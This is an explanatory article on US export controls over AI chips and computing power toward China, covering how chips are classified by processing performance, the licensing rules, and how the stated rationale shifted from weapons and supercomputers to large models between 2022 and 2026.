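# Access to Computing Power as a Lever in US Policy toward China

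## AI chips, computing power and the US rules on exporting them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make those processors, arguing that both could strengthen China's military. The first rules covered physical goods. Since November 2026 the restrictions have also covered computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. American officials, companies and researchers disagree about how to use access to computing power in policy toward China. Some would withhold it, and some would sell it so that Chinese developers keep relying on American suppliers. Others would license it country by country, trade it for concessions, or stop using it as leverage.

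The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in goods with both civil and military uses. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, President Trump ordered federal departments in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, so "SI chips" in the newest US texts are the same goods as "AI chips".

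### Training a model and running it

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity to do arithmetic. Depending on the purpose, people count it in chips, in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours. Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI model is multiplying large tables of numbers together. An ordinary computer's central processor does a few multiplications at a time, while an AI chip does thousands in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on a screen, became the standard hardware for AI for this reason (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The Californian company Nvidia sells most of them. Its A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell chips come up throughout the policy debate, as does the H20, a weaker chip it made for the Chinese market.

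Developers need compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, the model processes an enormous body of text or other data while software adjusts its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the parameters unchanged. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service produces answers for millions of people every day. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning work, and one by Google that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021.

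Training a large AI model takes far more than a hundred chips. Consider a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which a US executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) required developers to notify the government. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a single one would need some 3,200 years. Twenty thousand of them would need about two months at peak speed, and longer in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Each chip handles a slice of the data or of the model and must exchange results with the others at every step, so the cables and switches between chips are part of the computing power too.

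Running one copy of a model takes fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a few dozen chips might be enough for one copy of a large model. But serving the public means running many copies at once, which also takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres.

Developers have met their growing need for computing power mostly by buying more hardware. According to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 on, while the computing performance that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. A developer who can buy only a few of the best chips is therefore at a disadvantage to one who can buy hundreds of thousands.

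### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Training a model takes data, algorithms, compute, and people who know how to combine them. A government that wanted to hold back another country's AI could in principle restrict any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most promising one to act on because it is detectable, excludable, and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is very concentrated.

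Large clusters are hard to hide. One that Amazon announced in 2023, with 20,000 H100s, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The building for such a cluster can cover several football fields and needs a large power supply. The same researchers point out that detection has limits, because an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show which models its customers train there.

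Excludability is the property that matters most for export policy. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one customer occupies it nobody else can use it. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone who downloads a published method can copy it at almost no cost and no authority can recall the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, pose the same difficulty today. But the power to exclude people from using chips lies with whoever runs the data centre. If a company in a third country lawfully buys chips and rents them out over a network, that company decides who uses them, and a government that wants to influence the decision needs a rule that binds the company.

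Compute is also easy to measure. Officials can count chips, and each chip has a published speed, memory size and data rate. An engineer's talent and the value of a new training method have no comparable measure.

The supply chain is where a few governments gain leverage over everyone else, because at several steps there is hardly anywhere else to go:

| Step | Who holds it | Where |
|---|---|---|
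| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 90% of data-centre GPUs in the early 2020s | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced contract manufacturing in 2020; Samsung had the rest | Taiwan, South Korea |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |

The market shares come from Sastry and colleagues and are some years old. Chip design has since become slightly less concentrated. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared each maker's best data-centre GPU year by year up to 2025 and found that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's performance lead without seriously threatening its dominance. Google and Amazon also now design chips for their own data centres. All of these designers still depend heavily on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC depends on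 ASML, whose machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon and took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

High-bandwidth memory gets less attention than the other steps in making AI chips, but its supply may be just as limited, and a company cannot finish its chips without it. It consists of stacked memory chips, which the manufacturer mounts beside the processor so that data can travel between them over a very wide connection. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. A fast processor with too little memory is idle much of the time.

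Sastry and colleagues concede that some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, need little compute, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. They say they describe the US export controls without endorsing them as wise or effective. The four properties they identify explain only why a government can restrict chips. The chip market is concentrated now, but China is spending heavily to change that.

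### How the rules measure a chip

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue in which every controlled product has a code. AI chips come under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. High-bandwidth memory has a paragraph of its own, 3A090.c. To decide which processors belong in 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set out two measures in its rule of October 2023. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

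TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. In practice, one multiplies the trillions of operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each input number. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this difference. For example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both give 4,800. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

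The bureau uses a chip's ordinary "dense" speed, but many data sheets advertise a "sparse" speed, which is typically twice as high. The chip reaches the sparse speed only when half of the numbers in certain groups are zero.

The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area takes in only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that manufacturers use in advanced processes. For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the October 2023 thresholds are these:

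- 3A090.a, the stricter tier: a TPP of 4,800 or more; or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b, the lower tier: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Under the 2023 rule, data-centre chips in the lower tier could qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception, so the exporter did not have to submit a full application. 3A090 does not cover chips for other markets, such as gaming, unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

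The density measure keeps designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could wire them back together. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would remain in the stricter tier.

Nvidia's own chips give the following results. The speeds are for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

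| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | October 2023 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | below both tiers |

The A100, which went on sale in 2020, exceeds both limits of the stricter tier by a few per cent. Nvidia made the H20 in response to the rule by taking the H100's design and reducing its computing performance. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the threshold in the lower tier's first test, and its performance density is slightly below the threshold in the second.

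The H20 kept its fast memory, which can move about 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from the processor, compared with about 3,350 for the standard H100. TPP does not measure this bandwidth, but it matters a great deal for running a language model, because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each new piece of text it generates. So although an H20 has only 15% of an H100's TPP, the gap can be far smaller at inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence after all. According to Nvidia's securities filing that month, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, and the government cited the risk that such chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau regularly uses such letters and can use them to control a product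 that no published threshold covers.

### From classification to licence

Once a chip has its export classification code, the exporter has to work out whether American law applies to the sale, whether the sale needs a licence and, if so, how officials will treat the application.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC fabricates most of them in Taiwan, and a shipment from there to Malaysia may never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers such shipments by extending the EAR to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment, provided that both the product and its destination fall within the rule's scope. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule can cover even a processor that a non-American company designs and a non-American factory makes. For AI chips, the destination scope is now worldwide.

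Next comes the licence requirement, which can arise from the destination, the buyer or the use.

The regulations sort destination countries into groups. In October 2023 the bureau required a licence to export AI chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except to countries also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. China is in D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, would have gone much further, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), most of the diffusion rule has been gone since 19 November 2026, and chip exports to the three D groups again need a licence. So do exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau sees a risk that buyers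 will pass chips on to China. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt, subject to reporting.

If licences depended only on a chip's destination, a Chinese company could avoid them by setting up a subsidiary in a country that needs no licence and buying there. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore also looks at where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. If either is in a D:5 country or Macau, the sale needs a licence wherever the chips are going. This test dates from 17 November 2023. After the government stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, exporters asked whether the test still applied, and the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed in May 2026 that it did. The foreign direct product rule also covers deals in which such a company is any party. The bureau's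 *AI Diffusion Rule* lists the purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee and end user as examples.

Some licence requirements apply to specific buyers. The Entity List contains companies, institutes and individuals whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been on it since 2019. For many entries, the requirement covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including goods that an unlisted firm in the same country could buy without a licence.

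Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on how the goods will be used. Goods can require a licence if they are for a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced chip factory. Since November 2026, chips can also require one if they are for a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides licence applications together with other departments, following a review policy set in the regulations. Applications are normally approved under a presumption of approval and refused under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review favours neither outcome. For AI chips going to China, the policy was a presumption of denial until January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed it to case-by-case review for chips with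 a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so the test now covers memory as well as processing performance.

The bureau names two chips that qualify. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, qualifies comfortably, while AMD's MI325X, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, is well over the limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that such a change could shrink the gap between the best controlled chip and the best one China can obtain from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. These figures match the TPP of a later Blackwell chip, the B300, divided by that of the H20 and the H200 respectively. They compare single chips and do not account for how many H200s officials will allow to be exported.

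Applicants must also have an independent American laboratory test samples of the chips in the United States before export. Shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. An application to send an H200 to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai can therefore be considered on its merits, while an application to send the same chip to the company's data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

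## How the aim moved from weapons and supercomputers to large language models

The chip rules grew out of an older policy on supercomputers. Countries that no longer test nuclear warheads by exploding them use supercomputer simulations to design and maintain them, and supercomputers can also calculate how a missile behaves in flight. For decades the United States therefore limited how fast a computer its companies could sell to China without a licence, and it raised the limit as ordinary computers got faster. Between 1996 and 2002 the limit for civilian buyers in China and similar countries rose from 7,000 million to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second.

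### Supercomputers, Huawei and SMIC

In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security put China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The university had used American processors to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, the latter then the fastest in the world. The notice, quoted in the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), described both machines as "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The US government also refused Intel's application for a licence to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2. Sixteen months after the listing, the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine with Chinese-designed processors, took first place in the world ranking.

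The bureau added five more organisations in June 2019 over their military ties and their work on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. In April 2021 it added seven more, among them the processor designer Phytium. It linked computing facilities of this kind to the design of stealth technology, space planes and hypersonic missiles. In each case the bureau was worried about a particular machine or its builder and restricted sales to that organisation, so a Chinese internet company could still buy the same American chips.

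The United States restricted Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC for other reasons. The bureau added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, after US prosecutors had accused the company of evading sanctions on Iran and while Washington was urging allies to keep its equipment out of their telephone networks. A year later the bureau extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools. In August 2020 it extended the rule again, to nearly any chip made with such tools and meant for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. In December 2020 the bureau added SMIC to the list because of its alleged ties to China's military industry, with a presumption of denial for licences to supply equipment uniquely needed to make chips of 10 nanometres and below.

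The later AI rules depend on tools that came out of the Huawei and SMIC cases, though neither case was about training AI models. With the Huawei rule, Washington showed that it could stop a Taiwanese factory from serving a Chinese customer. The SMIC listing tied the severity of a control to how advanced the chips were.

### Researchers begin to treat computing power as a strategic asset

While officials worked on telephone networks and missiles, a few researchers were asking what role hardware played in AI. Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) criticized most accounts of AI's effects for mentioning the growth in computing power without examining its role. The paper examined how chip designs and supply chains could shape which AI systems people build and where they can use them.

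Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) that an asset is strategic when it matters a great deal to a country and neither markets nor individual security agencies will look after it adequately by themselves. They described three ways this can happen. High entry costs and first-mover advantages can deter private investors, a technology can bring benefits across the economy and the armed forces that its maker cannot charge for, or a country can depend on a foreign supplier that has few substitutes and could cut it off. Advanced chips fit the last description closely. Their production is concentrated among a few suppliers, which made American planners nervous about relying on Taiwan but also gave them a way to withhold chips from China.

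In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reduced modern AI to computing power, algorithms and data, and discussed which policies could affect each. He joined the White House staff in 2021 and later became its special adviser on AI.

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. A generation is one step in manufacturing technology and usually takes two or three years. To keep that lead, the commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

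When Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at the commission's summit that July, he was still worried mainly about what America had lost (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Global Emerging Technology Summit*, 2021). He said the country had held more than 35 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and had taken that advantage for granted.

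### "As large of a lead as possible"

The US government first restricted AI chips specifically on 26 August 2022, in a letter to Nvidia. The company now needed a licence to send China or Russia its A100, the coming H100, or any later chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. AMD received a similar letter, which affected its MI250. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government wanted to address the risk of military use in the two countries. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales to China in that quarter were at stake.

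Three weeks later, on 16 September, Sullivan explained the thinking in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit*). He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, but that this no longer suited the times. He set a new goal for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, saying "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

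The two goals lead to different rules. Under a sliding scale, a chip becomes exportable once American customers have moved two generations beyond it, so China advances at the American pace with a delay of some years. To maximise the lead, officials can instead set a fixed limit. The Blackwell B200 has about seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the A100. If the limit stays just below the A100, each new generation widens the gap without any further decision in Washington. However, a fixed limit gives Chinese buyers more reason to pay for domestic substitutes than a sliding scale does, because they cannot expect better American chips to become available in a few years.

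Sullivan said the sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers. He drew a second lesson from those sanctions, that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" that harms adversaries and weakens their forces over time. Older export policy had mostly aimed just to keep particular goods out of particular weapons.

Sullivan's speech has become a standard reference in debates about AI, but AI was a small part of it. He grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum information systems in one family of important technologies, and named biotechnology and clean energy as others. He coupled the controls with spending at home, including $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, and with more visas for foreign scientists. He wanted the United States to lead in the technologies that underlie many industries and weapons.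 He did not mention language models, and his argument did not depend on what they could do.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

Three weeks later, the bureau turned the policy into a regulation that covered every buyer in China, rather than named buyers as earlier listings had. The bureau's reason was that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry, so an exporter can no longer tell which goods will end up in military hands.

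A chip fell under the new controls if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to ordinary working memory.
- Its processing performance, on the measure that the bureau later named TPP, came to 4,800 or more.

The A100 met both conditions, with 600 gigabytes per second over its links to other graphics processors and a score of 4,992. The first condition concerns how fast a chip can transfer data to and from other chips, which matters for training because the chips in a cluster must keep exchanging results.

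The Bureau of Industry and Security separately defined a supercomputer as any system theoretically capable of 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, and the space is roughly that of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. The double-precision threshold was nearly twice the peak of Tianhe-2 as first built, which was about 55 petaflops. The volume limit excludes slow computers spread through a warehouse. By Nvidia's published peak figures, about 1,500 H100s in such a space would count as a supercomputer, even if their owner used them only for AI.

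Anyone who knew that certain listed chips or computers would go into a Chinese supercomputer needed a licence, without exception, even for replacement parts that would normally not need one. The bureau also extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, much as it had done with Huawei. It expected about 1,600 additional licence applications a year from the new controls on chips and computers, but only five under the provision covering supercomputers, the older target.

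The second half of the rule restricted the machines, and the help from American citizens and companies, that Chinese factories needed to make advanced processors and memory. Without these restrictions, China could have used imported equipment to make the chips it could no longer import.

Nvidia responded to the threshold in about a month with the A800, an A100 with the links between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with links at 400 where the H100 had 900. Both were a third below the limit on link speed. Because the rule covered only chips that met both the link-speed and performance thresholds, a chip with slow enough links could be sold to China however fast it calculated. The H800 kept the H100's 16-bit performance, which was more than three times the threshold. The chips also kept nearly all of their value, since software engineers can partly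 compensate for slow links by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data.

### Did language models cause the policy?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nearly eight weeks after the October 2022 rule and three months after the letters to Nvidia and AMD. The rule therefore could not have been a response to ChatGPT's release, though many later accounts treat it as the start of a contest over large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that underlie ChatGPT and its rivals.

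The reasons the bureau gave in 2022 also concerned a different kind of AI from large language models. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making", along with electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also listed calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance that disregards human rights. The word "model" appears in that statement of reasons only as a verb, for computers that "model nuclear explosions". The choice of the 28 organisations reflects similar concerns. Seven are national supercomputing centres. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu are best known for facial recognition, and Dahua makes surveillance cameras.

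But officials did have AI in mind, as the chip threshold shows. Scientists who simulate explosions mostly need 64-bit precision, at which an A100 scores only about 1,250 on the bureau's measure, roughly a quarter of the 4,800 limit. The chip exceeds the limit because it is fast at lower-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for training neural networks but far less useful in physics. The rule therefore defined supercomputers by a measure suited to simulation and set the chip threshold by one suited to AI. The condition on links between chips suggests that officials were thinking of large clusters, though supercomputers also need fast links.

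OpenAI had already published GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers had found that such models improved predictably with more computing power. People who had studied this worked in the White House. They may well have expected large models to matter but still built the public case around weapons, where the government's legal authority was firmest. The published texts do not show what they privately expected, but they do show that the controls began before the public excitement over chatbots and that their justification did not depend on it.

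### Training becomes the named concern

A year later, on 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a revised rule that, for the first time, centred its explanation on training large models. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), warned of "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". A foundation model is trained on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. "Dual-use" means that a model can serve both civil and military purposes.

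In 2023 the bureau also described the purpose of its first rule differently. It wrote that the chips controlled in October 2022 mattered partly because AI models trained on them could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. In the 2022 text, it had referred to data processing and "AI applications". Readers who know the first rule only through the second can easily date the concern about training a year too early.

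The bureau now chose which chips to cover based on their usefulness for training AI models. It had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It named no products, but the description fits the A800 and H800, and the new thresholds covered both. The bureau dropped its test of the links between chips and relied on processing performance and performance density. It described the lower of its two tiers as chips that could train large AI systems if the buyer was "a sufficiently well-resourced actor", meaning one who could afford many of them. It also asked the public how to exempt more chips that raised no concern about large-scale training. The bureau had defended the abruptness of the first rule by saying that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

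Weapons remained part of the argument. The headline on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) still gave Chinese military modernisation as the threat. The rule itself described frontier models (the most capable at a given time) as dangerous because they had "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications". The bureau's examples included drones, target recognition, hypersonic missile guidance and cyberattacks.

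A program that recognises tanks in an image can be small, so a limit on large training clusters will hardly stop an army from building one. The argument for such limits is stronger for planning, cyberattacks and other work in which a more general model may be more useful. By grouping all of these together, the bureau avoided saying how much of the military danger came from the largest models. It also made the policy depend on the claim that general ability gained from computing power would turn into military strength. The 2015 listings had not needed that claim.

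### Thresholds for models and checks on cloud customers

Thirteen days after the revised rule, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The order did not control exports, but it required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners to report any large computing cluster, provisionally defined as machines in one data centre, joined by fast networks, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and, at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in less than two weeks.

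In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed regulations to collect these reports regularly, including the location of each cluster and its total computing power. Export officials had previously measured a chip or a machine, but the order was based on the computation used to train a model, wherever the developer's chips were. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but by then American officials had accepted the amount of training computation as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be.

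Renting was an obvious gap in this system. A Chinese company barred from buying an H100 can pay an American cloud provider for time on one without any chip crossing a border. The October 2023 rule described Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The bureau responded by checking the buyer's parent company, which covered purchases by subsidiaries but not rentals from other companies. It also asked for comments on whether cloud providers should have to identify their customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie told its clients that the particular concern behind the question was access to cloud computing for developing AI foundation models.

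In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. President Trump had ordered rules on identity checks in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers to hide their attacks, and President Biden's order added the reports on training. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. Such a rule would have given the government information only about the customers of American providers, and would not have covered a foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia.

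In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI that described large language models as the clearest sign of a shift toward general-purpose systems that need unprecedented concentrations of computing power. He directed agencies to protect American developers from foreign spying and to use frontier models in their own security work. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, presented the memorandum to officers at the National Defense University and thanked colleagues from the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department for their part in it. Two years earlier, he had listed AI as one of several computing technologies.

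### Memory, and a new description of the danger

Six weeks after that speech, in December 2024, the bureau restricted stacks of high-bandwidth memory that could move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area. All stacks then in production exceeded this limit. Controls on finished processors had left Chinese designers free to buy Korean memory for their own processors, and the new rule was meant to stop those purchases.

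The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the memory controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) on the grounds that advanced AI models and supercomputers need such memory. It wrote that these systems could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD" and support powerful cyberattacks. This language closely follows Executive Order 14110's definition of a dangerous foundation model and describes a different threat from the one cited in 2015. China's weapons laboratories employ experts, so a person who needs a chatbot's help to make a pathogen is more likely to be a terrorist or a criminal, in any country. Withholding memory from China addresses that danger only if a Chinese developer would otherwise release a more capable model with poor safeguards.

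The same rule also widened the economic aim from keeping products out of the Chinese military's hands to openly slowing China's semiconductor industry as well. It added controls on chipmaking machines to impede what Chinese leaders call an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry, which the bureau considered essential to their plan for a world-class military by 2049.

In its April 2025 letter on the H20, a chip valued mainly for running language models, the US government again relied on the older category, naming supercomputers as the risk.

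### Two directions in 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to extend licensing to the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarised the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving cooperative countries access to large clusters. The Trump administration's two main rules of 2026 rest on conflicting reasons.

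In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for sales of the H200 to China, citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, said in a press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already treats leadership as part of national security, and the bureau had said in 2023 that it did not want its controls to undercut U.S. leadership, but it now used that concern to justify the sales. In the January rule, the bureau attached conditions so that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That standard is much lower than the largest possible lead, and closer to the relative advantage that Sullivan had rejected.

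With the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security returned to the concern about training and applied it to rented computing power. It had taken a step in this direction in May 2025, when it warned that data centres might need a licence if they knew they were training models for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. The new rule applies without proof of a military customer. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the purpose as denying large amounts of computing power that could be used for the "training or running of advanced SI models" (that is, AI models). The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because they did not pose the same threat. The conditions under which a Chinese company can rent the same chips thus depend on the sort of model it wants to run.

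The argument for restricting computing power for large language models still ends with military risks. The bureau wrote that advanced models could help to develop weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms, and could support cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Between 2015 and 2026 the government moved its controls steadily further from the weapon itself, starting with the computers that simulate warheads, then moving to chips, the memory used with them, and finally rented time on computers in someone else's data center. Each step covers more civilian activity and makes the policy depend more on forecasts of what AI models will be able to do.

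| Date | What the measure covers | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2022 | Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250, by letter | Risk of military use in China and Russia |
| 7 October 2022 | Advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines | Weapons design, military decisions and surveillance |
| 17 October 2023 | More AI chips, and purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad | Training of frontier models with military uses |
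| 30 October 2023 | Reports on large training runs and clusters (Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025) | Safety and security of dual-use models |
| 29 January 2024 | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers (proposal only) | Cyberattacks and foreign training of dangerous models |
| 2 December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines | Models that aid weapons and cyberattacks; China's drive for its own chip industry |
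| 15 January 2025 | AI chips worldwide and some model parameters (AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, by letter | Risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer |
| 15 January 2026 | H200-class chips for China, now open to case-by-case approval | American leadership in AI |
| 19 November 2026 | Data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies; chips for five more countries | Training and running of advanced models; diversion |

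## The case for denial: withhold computing power to keep a lead

Supporters of denial want the United States to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from China for as long as it can. They include former Biden officials, Republican committee chairmen, Democratic senators and researchers at several Washington think tanks. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, takes the strictest position. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that he wants to prohibit all exports of AI chips to China. Most supporters in Congress want only a ban on the most powerful chips and a say over sales of the rest.

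The technology industry is split. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes the main bill. Khawam points out that both sides have money at stake, since chipmakers profit from sales to China and AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips.

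### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will largely decide which countries are strongest, militarily and economically.
2. Computing power limits who can build the best models and run them on a large scale.
3. The United States and its allies control the supply of computing power.
4. By withholding it, they can therefore keep China's AI behind their own.
5. That lead makes the United States safer, or gives it a stronger hand in negotiations.

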